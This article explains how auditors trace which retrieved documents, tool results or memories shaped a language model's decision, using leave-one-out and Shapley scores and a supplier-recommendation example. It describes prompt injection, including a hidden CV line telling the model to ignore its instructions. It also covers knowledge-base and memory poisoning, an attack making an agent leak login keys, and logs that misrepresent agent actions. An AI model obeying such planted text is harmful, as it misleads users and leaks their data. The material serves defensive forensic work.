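# Auditing recorded language-model decisions by tracing the influence of context items

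## What an audit of a recorded decision tries to establish

Auditing a recorded decision means investigating why a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, gave a particular answer or took a particular action. The auditor works from a decision record, which contains the model's input text, its output, and the model version and settings. The auditor tries to find which pieces of the input shaped the output, then judges whether the pattern of influence suggests that somebody planted text in the input.

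The problem arises because assistants now supplement their training and the user's question with web pages, company files, emails and notes from earlier conversations, some of which outsiders can write.

### How text from many authors reaches one context

The context is all the text available to a model when it produces an output. The developer writes part of it, usually a set of standing instructions, and the user writes the request. Much of the rest comes from retrieval, tools and memory.

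*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, as a two-step process. First, an encoder turns the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system retrieves the K passages in a knowledge base whose stored embeddings match it best. Then the language model receives the question with those passages and writes a response. K is often small, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues) sets it to five in its experiments.

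The response can also be a tool call, such as a request to search the web, query a database or send an email, which the surrounding application executes instead of displaying. The result comes back as more text in the context, and the model continues from there. A bad document in the context can therefore lead to a harmful action, in addition to errors in what the model writes.

Memory carries text from one conversation into the next. Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT store a user's preferences, details of past projects and explicit rules about how to respond (Microsoft, 2026). Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, distinguishes two ways a stored memory can enter the context. The model may fetch it with a tool call, which leaves an entry in the log, or the software around the model may insert it automatically,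 in which case it won't appear in a log of the model's tool calls.

All of this ends up in one string. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, write the arrangement as

O = f(I ⊕ T₁ ⊕ T₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Tₙ)

where I is the instruction, T₁ to Tₙ are the texts in the context, f is the model, O is the output, and ⊕ means joining strings end to end. Each separable piece, whether a retrieved passage, a tool result, a stored memory, a user message or a system instruction, is a context item.

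Chat products label the parts of a model's input. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each with a role such as developer, user or tool. But these labels do not reliably separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to put instructions ahead of anything in the data that resembles one, but David C thinks it quite possible that no such measure will ever fully prevent models from following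 instructions hidden in data.

### Three ways to plant text

Adversarial seeding means placing text where a model will later retrieve it, in order to change its output. The simplest form is a false passage in a knowledge base. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an attacker adds passages in which Tim Cook runs OpenAI. When a user asks who the CEO of OpenAI is, the system answers "Tim Cook". For this to work, a passage has to rank among the K best matches for the question and then make the false answer more likely, but it doesn't have to contain any instruction.

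Indirect prompt injection is seeding in which the planted text acts as an instruction. In an example from David C, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

Until recently, it was unclear how often such text reaches a model in practice, because many experiments put it directly in the model's input. Chang and colleagues tested the retrieval step on 11 standard document collections. Malicious text whose wording had not been tuned for retrieval never came up for natural questions, because legitimate documents on the topic matched better. After they tuned the wording, it came up nearly every time. In one multi-agent setup, the user asked only for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single planted email led OpenAI's GPT-4o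 to send out the user's login keys in over 80% of trials.

Poisoning an assistant's memory makes planted text last longer. Microsoft found companies using this technique for advertising. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a ready-made prompt. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Microsoft reports that the effectiveness of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, but gives no count of recommendations that changed as a result. The technique makes an auditor's job harder because the prompt enters the conversation as though the user had typed it, and the memory it creates looks like one of the user's own preferences.

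An agent can also copy a memory into other entries. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, distinguishes persistence, in which the original entry stays in the store and reappears in later sessions, from propagation, in which the agent writes new entries with the same content or rewrites harmless ones to include it. After propagation, an auditor who finds and deletes the original entry may leave behind copies that still work.

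### One recommendation, four questions

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an assistant which of several suppliers to use. The system retrieves five documents, and the assistant recommends supplier B. Two of the documents are nearly identical reviews full of praise for B. A colleague who has had trouble with B opens the decision record and wonders whether somebody rigged the answer.

B, or an agency working for B, may have written two pages to match the question a buyer would ask and put them on sites the retriever covers. But the record would look the same if two trade sites had copied one press release, or if a satisfied customer had posted one honest review in two places. A less clear-cut possibility is that B's marketing staff wrote both reviews to impress human readers and never thought about assistants.

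An auditor can ask four separate things about the recommendation:

1. What was in the context?
2. Which item changed the output?
3. Was that item permitted to do so?
4. Did someone plant it to cause this result?

People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next, but each further question needs evidence beyond what was used to answer the one before it.

To establish what was in the context, the auditor needs the complete saved input. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. The context may have held more than the five documents. In Microsoft's invented example of memory poisoning, a finance chief clicks a summary button, forgets about it, and weeks later commits millions to a cloud vendor on an assistant's advice. If something similar happened to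 the purchasing manager, the cause is a line in the assistant's memory, which the auditor would not find in the five documents.

Even a complete context does not show which item mattered. Both reviews praise B, but B may have had the best prices in the other three documents. Influence is how much the probability of the recorded output changes when someone removes or alters an item, so the evidence has to come from comparing the context with and without the item. Near-identical reviews complicate the comparison, because when one is removed, the other can still have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues propose a simple way to check whether the documents mattered at all, which is to ask the model the question with no retrieved text and see whether it gives the same wrong answer. If it does, the error probably comes from the model itself. They collected 100 wrong answers produced without poisoning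 from each of their datasets, and report that their system identified 97% of them as harmless in origin. The check covers only one kind of innocent error, though. If an honest document is out of date, the model may well answer differently without it, and the check would not clear the document.

Traceback is the search for the context items responsible for an output already known or suspected to be wrong. It can succeed without finding any wrongdoing. Google's AI Overviews, which puts generated answers above search results, once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. Wang and colleagues trace the advice to a Reddit comment in the model's context that was written as a joke, not as an attack. They therefore list debugging among the uses of traceback, alongside forensic work after an attack.

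Suppose a comparison shows that the reviews did tip the recommendation toward B. The purchasing manager may have wanted this, since customer reviews are normal evidence about a supplier. Proper and improper influences can be equally large, so the auditor also has to check authorization, meaning whether the user or a policy permitted the action and permitted the given source to determine it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such policy. Every instruction has an authority level, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, quotes the rule most relevant to planted text, which is that by default the model must treat instructions inside quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information and must not follow them. Under that rule, a review's report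 that B delivers on time may influence the recommendation, but a line telling assistants to rank B first may not. The model also needs authorization for the action it takes. A manager who asks for advice has not approved a purchase, so a tool call that placed an order with B would be improper even if both reviews were honest. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so an auditor cannot infer from the rule that the model obeyed it.

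Even an unauthorized influence need not come from an attacker. A page written for B's own sales staff might include the line "always list B first", and an assistant that retrieved the page and followed the line would have acted on an unauthorized instruction that nobody had planted. Whether someone planted the two reviews depends on who wrote them, when, and for what purpose. To find out, the auditor needs their provenance, the recorded history of where an item came from, who wrote it and how it reached the context. Influence scores don't include this information. Leong found the same limit in tool logs. In the attacks Leong studied, an agent fetches a planted value from memory and then sends a message, but harmless tasks that rely on memory leave the same sequence in the log. Leong concludes that the sequence is a precondition of the attack and not evidence of malice. An auditor who has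 only such a pattern can raise a flag, meaning a report that the pattern is consistent with an attack, but would need much more evidence to prove one.

The label can also be disputed when the purpose is fairly plain. Every prompt in Microsoft's sample came from a real business, "not hackers or scammers", and the wording leaves little doubt that the businesses meant to steer assistants. Microsoft calls this poisoning, arguing that it happens without the user's clear awareness or informed consent, while sellers of the tools market them as a growth hack for search optimization. If B did write the reviews for assistants to find, it would presumably call them marketing, and the auditor would have to judge them by what the purchasing manager and her company had allowed.

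Proving that text was planted also does not show that it had any effect. The untuned passages that Chang and colleagues wrote were malicious by design but never reached a context. A planted review might reach the context and change nothing, because B would have won on price anyway. An email in which B's agency boasts of writing the reviews would establish who planted them and why, but the auditor would still have to show that the reviews caused this recommendation.

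### Audits after the event and filters before it

A filter acts before anyone uses the output, and might discard a suspicious document, hold back an answer or stop a tool call. An audit starts after an output has caused harm or doubt, and helps investigators find out what happened and repair the system. Zhang and colleagues justify starting later on the grounds that sophisticated attackers often get around defenses against poisoning. One defense, RobustRAG, generates an answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers. It fails when an attacker controls more than half of the retrieved texts for a question, such as three planted reviews out of five.

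The same measurements of influence can serve both purposes. After an agent has behaved harmfully, *MemAudit* (2026) estimates how much each stored memory contributed, combines this with a search for structural anomalies in the memory store, and ranks the memories for removal. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to quantify how much a retrieved memory contributes to a possible drift while the agent is still working. Influence can be measured at either time because the measurement needs only a context, an output and a model to run, and all three exist once the model has drafted an answer. If the model and its settings have not changed, taking out the two reviews and recomputing the probability of "supplier B" should give the same number before the purchasing manager sees the answer as it does a month later.

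A filter, however, has to judge every request, most of them harmless, and each false alarm holds up someone's work. An auditor can take time over a few selected cases. RAGOrigin, the traceback method of Zhang and colleagues, needed at most 2.11 seconds per reported error on a knowledge base of more than 8.5 million texts, using a machine with eight GPUs. The question-answering system itself took 1.37 seconds to answer a question from that knowledge base. An auditor can accept the tracing delay, but adding it before every answer would more than double the response time. RAGOrigin also relies on a user's report that the answer was wrong, which a filter does not have.

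Relying on reports is also risky, because a rival of supplier B could report a sound recommendation as an error, hoping that the audit will blame B's honest reviews and that the operator will delete them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such false reports can mislead RAGOrigin, and recommend adding a human check.

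## What it means for a context item to influence an output

The decision record for supplier B covers only the run in which both reviews were present. To measure the reviews' influence, the auditor has to remove them from the saved context and compute how probable the recorded output is without them.

### Three scores built from the same probabilities

Let N be the set of n items under investigation, and let S be any subset of N. We define v(S) as the probability the model assigns to the recorded output when the context contains the items in S and the parts the auditor never removes, such as the user's question. v(N) is the probability in the original context, and v(∅), also written v(none), is the probability with all n items removed.

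The auditor can compute v(S) from the recorded output, without generating a new answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the auditor can supply the altered context followed by the recorded output and note the probability of each token in that output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole response. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the original output while varying the retrieved documents, which avoids comparing answers that differ in wording and length.

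The product of a few hundred token probabilities is very small, so researchers often use its logarithm. This can change the conclusion about how context items interact. Suppose either of two pages alone raises the probability of an output from 0.10 to 0.30, and both together raise it to 0.90. The first page added raises the probability by 0.20 and the second by 0.60, so the pages appear to strengthen each other's effect. On a logarithmic scale, both pages add the same amount because each triples the probability. The supplier example below uses plain probabilities because they are easier to read.

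The leave-one-out score of item i is the drop in probability when the auditor removes i and keeps everything else:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N ∖ {i})

A negative score means that the item made the output less likely.

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. The auditor imagines adding the items to the context one at a time, in some order, and notes how much v changes when item i arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

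φ(i) = Σ over S ⊆ N ∖ {i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the items in S come before i. The Shapley values of all the items sum to the whole effect, v(N) − v(∅). Leave-one-out scores can sum to much less or much more than the whole effect.

The pairwise interaction compares what two items do together with the sum of what each does alone:

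I(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

The interaction between two context items is zero when their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects, negative when the items overlap, and positive when their joint effect is larger than that sum. This is the two-item case of a formula that *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses to divide credit among cooperating AI agents.

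### Two reviews that repeat each other

Suppose the auditor varies only the two reviews of supplier B and leaves the other three documents, the purchasing manager's question and the system's instructions in place. With neither review, the probability of "supplier B" is 0.20. With either one alone it is 0.88, and with both it is 0.90.

Removing either review alone lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, so each review has a leave-one-out score of 0.02. An auditor who ranked the five documents by this score could easily place both reviews at the bottom, although together they raised the probability by 0.70. The Shapley value reflects their influence better, giving each review 0.35. In half of the orders a review is added before the other and raises the probability by 0.68, and in the other half it is added after and raises it by 0.02, for an average of 0.35. The interaction between the reviews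 is 0.90 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.20 = −0.66, so their effects overlap heavily.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes the same failure in the context of paying the writers of product reviews. If two documents contain the same good material, leave-one-out gives each a value near zero, and anyone who dropped both for that reason would lose everything they contributed. An attacker could use this to mislead an auditor by planting the same claim twice, so that each copy hides the effect of the other.

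*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes an example written to expose how leave-one-out fails when sentences repeat the same information. The context has ten sentences, and the question asks for the current dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Two sentences gave the new dose and two named the issuer. All four had leave-one-out scores between −0.1 and 0.1, but their estimated Shapley values ranged from 0.5 to 0.8. The scores came from a small network trained to judge which sentences are useful, so they don't measure any language model's behavior. On HotpotQA, a standard set of questions that need evidence from several documents, both methods ranked a supporting sentence above a distracting one in about 78% of pairs. Leave-one-out may therefore look adequate on ordinary test data and still fail on a context that someone has filled with copies.

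In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four language models questions about long documents in which the necessary fact appeared more than once, then covered the passage or chart that human annotators had marked as the source. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct after this but became wrong once the team covered every copy it had found. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the team chose them so that a copy was always present. Still, duplication is common even without an attacker. In a broader sample from one of the benchmarks, 19.5% of questions had a copy of a required fact outside the marked source, often because a report restated a chart in its text.

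Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026) define an item's contribution as the information it provides about the output that the rest of the context does not. They worry that crediting every repetition will make one claim copied many times look like agreement among many sources. In their example, a person asks the way to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats it, C says to turn right, and the person turns left. They argue that A should get the credit and B almost none. But their formula does not favor A over B, and they prove that it gives exact duplicates zero each. The worry about false agreement is reasonable, but an investigator using this definition can miss planted text that appears more than once, as with leave-one-out.

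### Two pages that work only together

Now suppose instead that one document describes a certificate as the best sign of a reliable supplier, and the other lists the certificate's holders, including B. Neither document helps B on its own, so the probability stays at 0.20 when the context contains only one of them or neither. With both, the model combines the information and the probability rises to 0.90.

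| | Near-identical reviews | Pages that work only together |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| v(either one) | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| v(both) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out score, each | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value, each | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Interaction | −0.66 | +0.70 |

Removing either page now undoes the whole effect, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0.70, and the two scores add up to twice the real change. Each page's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 0.70, or 0.35, the same as for the reviews. A reader of a report that listed only Shapley values could not tell these two opposite situations apart.

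With two items, an item's Shapley value equals its effect alone plus half of the interaction, because the formula splits any joint effect equally between the two items. This gives 0.68 − 0.33 = 0.35 for the reviews and 0 + 0.35 = 0.35 for the certificate pages. The leave-one-out score equals the item's effect alone plus the whole interaction, so it is lower than the effect alone when the items overlap and higher when they act jointly.

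An auditor can avoid the confusion by reporting both the effect of an item alone and the effect of removing it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, use two such measures for groups of items. Sufficiency is the share of the context's benefit that returns when the model is given only the selected items, and necessity is the share that disappears when those items are removed. Trinh et al. compute both from answer accuracy, but the same ratios work with v. Each review is about 97% sufficient and 3% necessary, while each certificate page is 0% sufficient and 100% necessary.

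These scores don't determine which items the auditor should remove together. Suppose a satisfied customer wrote one of the reviews and B's agency copied it onto a second site. Without the agency's copy, the probability of recommending B would still have been 0.88, so a score of 0.02 fairly measures the agency's effect. If the agency wrote both reviews, the relevant comparison is between 0.90 and 0.20. The context and the output are the same in both cases, so the auditor can choose the right comparison only by knowing where the reviews came from. Yuan and colleagues point out that a removal test also cannot show which of two copies the model used.

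### The number of evaluations

Leave-one-out takes n + 1 evaluations of v, one for the full context and one for each removal. Exact Shapley values require evaluating v for every possible selection of items, which takes 2ⁿ evaluations. For the five documents in the supplier example, leave-one-out takes 6 evaluations and exact Shapley values take 32. With twenty items, the counts rise to 21 and more than a million. *ContextCite* includes an example that splits an article into 98 sentences, for which exact Shapley values would take about 3 × 10²⁹ evaluations.

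Exact calculation is therefore practical only for short lists. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used eight reviews per question, which requires 255 summaries if an empty selection is given a value of zero. For longer contexts, researchers estimate the values from a sample of selections. Ye and Yoganarasimhan also found large errors in two simpler methods. Dividing the credit equally among the reviews missed the Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and dividing it according to how well each review matched the question missed by more than 30%. A document's rank in the search results is thus a poor guide to how much it contributed.

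Checking every pair of items is a way to look for duplicates with fewer evaluations. It takes 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 of them, or 211 for twenty items. The auditor also has to decide whether to keep the other items in the context during the check. If they are kept and an attacker has planted three copies of a review, the third copy can still influence the output after any two are removed, so the check doesn't detect the copies.

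### Choices that change the answer

Two competent auditors can compute the same score for the same document and get different numbers, because the definition leaves several things open.

One of these is how to divide the context into items. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, but note that a source could also be a word, a paragraph or a document. Large items can hide the important part, such as one planted sentence in a long and otherwise legitimate page. Small items create more of the interactions described above, because a claim and the reason for it may fall into separate items. Division also dilutes credit. If the auditor treats the two reviews as one item, that item has a leave-one-out score of 0.70. If an attacker spreads the same claim over seven identical pages, each page gets a Shapley value of about 0.10, which could fall below the auditor's threshold. Yuan and colleagues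 saw this dilution when they applied ContextCite to their documents. A passage whose fact also appeared elsewhere scored about a third as much as a passage with no copies, while all the copies together scored about as much as the single passage.

The auditor also has to decide what, if anything, replaces a removed item. They might delete the text, leave a placeholder, or substitute another document, and each choice makes a different comparison. Deleting a review compares having it in the context with having nothing in its place. But the retriever in the supplier example always returns five documents, so if B's agency had never written the review, the sixth-ranked document would have been included instead. An auditor who wants to know how the agency's review changed the output should therefore substitute that document.

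Removal can also produce a context unlike any the model would meet in use. For example, deleting every document can leave an instruction to answer from the documents below with nothing below it, and deleting a tool result can leave a request with no reply. The output may then change because the input is malformed, and the score will include this change in the influence of the missing text. Shapley values are more exposed to this problem than leave-one-out because they average over many selections in which most of the context is gone. One safeguard is to remove something irrelevant of the same size and check how much the output changes. Yuan and colleagues did this by covering random lines, and measured changes of about 4% to 10%, well below the effect of covering every copy of the fact.

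The opposite error is to leave some of the item's information in the input. For two of their four models, Yuan and colleagues found that too many answers stayed the same after they covered what they believed was the only source. For 22 of these 30 answers, the fact was still somewhere in the input, where a text search had missed it. Before concluding that an item had no influence, the auditor should check that none of its content remains in the input.

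The auditor must next choose a target, the part of the output whose probability v measures. If the target is the whole response, every document that shaped the wording gets a high score. For example, if the model took its description of delivery times from an honest price list, removing the list makes the original text much less likely, even if the model would still have recommended B. The phrase "supplier B" is a better target for this audit. If the assistant had placed an order with a tool call, the auditor could score each argument of the call separately, because one document might have determined the supplier and another the delivery address. Randl and colleagues use even smaller targets, scoring each token of the output.

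A narrow target can hide an item's influence if the text before the target already reflects that item. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the probability of a selected statement given the context and everything the model wrote before that statement. If the recorded answer begins "Given its outstanding reviews, I recommend", then "supplier B" may remain likely after the auditor deletes the reviews, because the opening still indicates that some supplier has outstanding reviews. The auditor could avoid this by starting the target before the answer first refers to the reviews. The same problem can arise when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) treats pieces of that reasoning as items, which shows how the answer depended on the reasoning but not how the reasoning depended on the documents.

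The result also depends on the items the auditor leaves in place. Suppose the assistant's memory contains a planted line favoring B, and the auditor varies only the documents. Then v(none) might be 0.85 instead of 0.20. The reviews could add at most 0.05 to reach the same 0.90, and the auditor would clear the documents without testing the memory. When an agent works in several steps, Jiang and colleagues note that each change can alter the context that follows. The auditor must therefore also decide whether to keep the later steps as recorded or let the model redo them.

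What a model learned in training can act like another copy of a document, one that the auditor cannot remove. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a page explaining that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the page changes nothing, so the page scores near zero even though it is correct and relevant. They also compared rankings of context items before and after training models on some of the same material. For one model, Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43 across four scoring methods, on a scale where 1 means identical.

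Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because they think a document that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model already knows. For an audit, the change in score is at least partly correct, because a document has less effect on the output once the model has learned the fact it states. Their result still means that an auditor must compute scores with the same model version that made the decision, and that a low score is not evidence that a document was irrelevant to the question.

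### Causing a statement and supporting it

A context item can cause a model to produce a statement without supporting it, and can support a statement that the model would have produced anyway. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call methods that look for causes contributive and methods that look for support corroborative. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a corroborative method may return nothing because nothing in the context supports the claim, but a contributive method should find the misread sentence.

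Suppose that one of the other three documents in the supplier example is a price list showing B as the cheapest. It supports the recommendation, and the assistant might well cite it. But if the probability of "supplier B" is the same with and without the price list, the price list did not cause the recommendation. An answer may therefore cite a document that had no effect on it, and an auditor who checked only the cited documents could miss the reviews.

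You can't always tell from a score's name whether it measures support or influence. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes a way to divide credit for a search engine's generated answer among its sources. The method breaks the answer into key points, rates how well each source supports each point, and values a set of sources by the best support each point receives. It then computes Shapley values from these ratings. If one review supports a point at 0.9 and a near-copy supports it at 0.8, the first gets 0.5 and the second 0.4. These are Shapley values, but the value function v measures support, so a source can get a high value without having changed the answer.

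Measuring both influence and support can help an auditor. An instruction in a web page for assistants to rank supplier B first may cause the recommendation, but it is no evidence that B is a good supplier. High influence with no support is a reason to look more closely at an item, although a misread sentence or an ordinary formatting instruction from the user would show the same pattern. False passages are harder to catch this way. The planted text naming Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI both causes and supports the wrong answer, just as an accurate source would cause and support a correct one.

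## What the saved log can show without re-running the model

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values require running the model on altered contexts, but the auditor of the supplier B recommendation can learn some things just by reading the decision record. The record can show whether a review was in the context, whether the review arrived before the assistant made its recommendation, and whether a value in a tool call, such as an account number, also appears in one of the documents. The auditor can rule out any review that entered the context after the recommendation, since it arrived too late to have an influence. But the record can't show whether a review that arrived in time made any difference.

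### What a usable record contains

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, studied how well investigators can reconstruct an agent's actions from saved logs. They recommend keeping the tool calls and results in order, the user's original request, the agent's own explanation, and a table that links each source identifier to the record it stands for. An audit of influence needs somewhat more:

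| Part of the record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The full context, in the order the model received it | Only items in the context can have influenced the output, and re-running the model requires the same text |
| An identifier for each item, tied to its exact text | A web page may have changed since the decision, and "source 3" means nothing unless the auditor can look it up |
| The channel each item came through | A tool result can contain text that imitates a message from the user |
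| The retriever's query, results and match scores, including documents just below the cutoff | These explain why a document came up and which one would have taken its place |
| The model version and settings | The same document can have a different influence on another version |
| Tool calls with their arguments and results, grouped by model reply | The arguments specify the action, and the grouping shows which results the model had already received |
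| Anything the assistant wrote to memory | Planted text may have entered in an earlier conversation |

A record can name the model and still not identify the exact system configuration that ran. In one of Leong's experiments on memory poisoning, the service running GPT-4.1 reported three different configurations over 324 trials under the same model name, so an auditor who had saved only the name would have missed the changes.

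The same experiment shows why it matters which tool calls a model requested together. A model can request several calls in one reply, before it has seen the result of any of them. Leong's software saved the calls as a single numbered list, without marking which ones the model had requested together. In 140 of the 324 sessions, the model might therefore have written an email draft before it saw the result of a memory lookup listed earlier in the log. If so, the lookup could not have influenced the draft.

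### What common logs leave out

Many companies monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does. Its conventions for language models define fields for the model's name, the type of operation and the number of tokens. Recording prompts and outputs is optional, and an early version of the *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required monitoring software to let the operator turn it off, partly because the text can contain personal information. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have no copy of the reviews that its assistant read.

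The conventions have since become more useful to auditors. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.40 added a separate entry for retrieval. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, lists memory operations and tool execution among the events the conventions now cover, but notes that each operator still decides whether to keep the content. A retrieval entry may therefore show that a search took place but omit the text it returned.

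Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, compared types of records by whether an auditor could use them to answer six questions: where a risk entered, how it developed, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, why the harmful action happened, and what damage followed. They judged that ordinary logs give no direct help with how a risk developed, whether it spread or why the action happened, and only partial help with the rest. They give the example of a deleted file, for which the log entry would be the same whether the user requested the deletion or a poisoned document led to it.

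Li and colleagues propose a graph that connects documents, memories and tools to an agent's goals, reasoning and actions. They rate it as the only format that fully answers all six questions, but they were rating their own design. Such a graph would make it easier to follow a review from the search result to the recommendation, but not to tell whether the review changed the recommendation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

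Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organization using the system monitor its operation. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now take effect on December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is August 2, 2028. The postponement did not change the content of Article 12.

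The duty also covers only some of the systems an auditor might investigate. Annex III includes recruitment, so the duty would cover the CV-scoring system in David C's example of a hidden instruction. An assistant that compares suppliers for a purchasing manager would probably not be covered.

How much a covered system must record is less clear. AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026*, a page by a company that sells compliance software, interprets Article 12 as requiring logs detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of events, and argues that only signed records written before each action are sufficient. This goes beyond the article's wording, which for most systems states the purpose of the logs but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A company could plausibly comply by logging which documents were retrieved without saving their text. If a document later changed, an auditor would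 struggle to measure its influence.

### Whether the record is accurate

Even a detailed log may be wrong. The software that runs an agent, called its harness, writes the log as well as passing messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the log to hearsay in court because it contains only the harness's account. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

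Dai and colleagues kept a separate log of the traffic between several harnesses and their models to find out what the saved records omit. One harness, the widely used coding agent SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and sent an instruction to make a single call, but saved neither message in the record. It dropped tool calls for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Someone reading one of these records would not know that the model had received this kind of instruction before its next step. The researchers found that 33 of the 365 records they had not altered would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

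A common proposal for making logs trustworthy is to detect later changes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a ledger that makes tampering evident. This protects a log once it is written, but can't correct an entry that was false from the start. Dai and colleagues tested this limitation on aider, another coding agent. They added a chain of hashes, short codes computed from the text that no longer match if someone edits it. They then made aider leave out a model reply or invent a sentence as it wrote the log. All 28 false records passed the hash check.

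Careful reading did not reliably catch false records either. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records and asked language models to judge whether each record was genuine. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, caught 37%.

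Comparing the record with the separate log worked much better. With rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations in a later set of runs and flagged none of 84 clean records. All these runs were coding tasks, so error rates could differ for an assistant that searches the web or reads email. But the method needs only a second account of the same events. In those runs, the model provider's stored copy of each call matched the researchers' log exactly, so if the purchasing manager's auditor doubts the assistant's log, they may be able to check it against the provider's copy.

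### When a memory lookup leaves a trace

A stored memory can reach the context through a tool call or through software that inserts it automatically. Leong tested how this difference affects an auditor who has only the log of tool calls.

In Leong's main attack, a planted document causes an agent to save a false rule about where to send certain emails. When the user asks for a routine email in a later session, the agent looks up the rule and sends the message to the attacker's address. If the address is stored only in memory, and the agent can read memory only by calling a tool, it must call the tool before sending the message, so the log will contain a lookup followed by a send.

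Leong examined 289 successful attacks under these conditions and found no violations, meaning a lookup came first every time. The attacks covered 87 scenarios, four models and two ways of leaking information (email and document sharing). Leong describes the result as close to true by definition, given the assumption about how the agent reads memory. The 289 attacks are also weaker evidence than 289 independent cases would be, because repeated runs of the same scenario usually have the same outcome. When Leong counted scenarios instead of runs, no individual experiment was large enough to rule out a violation rate of 10%.

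A tool log doesn't record memory retrieval when the surrounding software does it. A typical system compares the user's request with the stored memories and adds the closest matches to the context before the model starts, so the model makes no tool call. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, Leong applied a detector trained on the tool logs of earlier attacks. When the agent had to look up its memories, 39 of 60 attacks succeeded and the detector flagged all 39. When the software inserted the memories, 57 of 60 succeeded and the detector flagged none. The two setups also differed in framework and available tools, which is hard to avoid because removing the memory tool is what keeps the retrieval out of the log.

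A log can also lead an auditor to blame a harmless memory. In another experiment, Leong put the false rule directly into the context and stored only harmless facts in memory. In 12 of the 40 successful attacks, the agent looked up some of these facts before it sent the message, so the log contained a lookup followed by a send, just as in the original attack. An auditor can avoid this mistake only if the log includes the text that each lookup returned.

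The attack might have succeeded even without the lookup that returned the false rule. Leong gave agents the rule in their context and varied whether memory also held it. The agents still retrieved the rule in all 108 trials where memory held it, and in none of the 108 where it did not. The results were the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. An auditor who finds the planted rule in a logged lookup should therefore check the rest of the context for a second copy, as with supplier B's two reviews.

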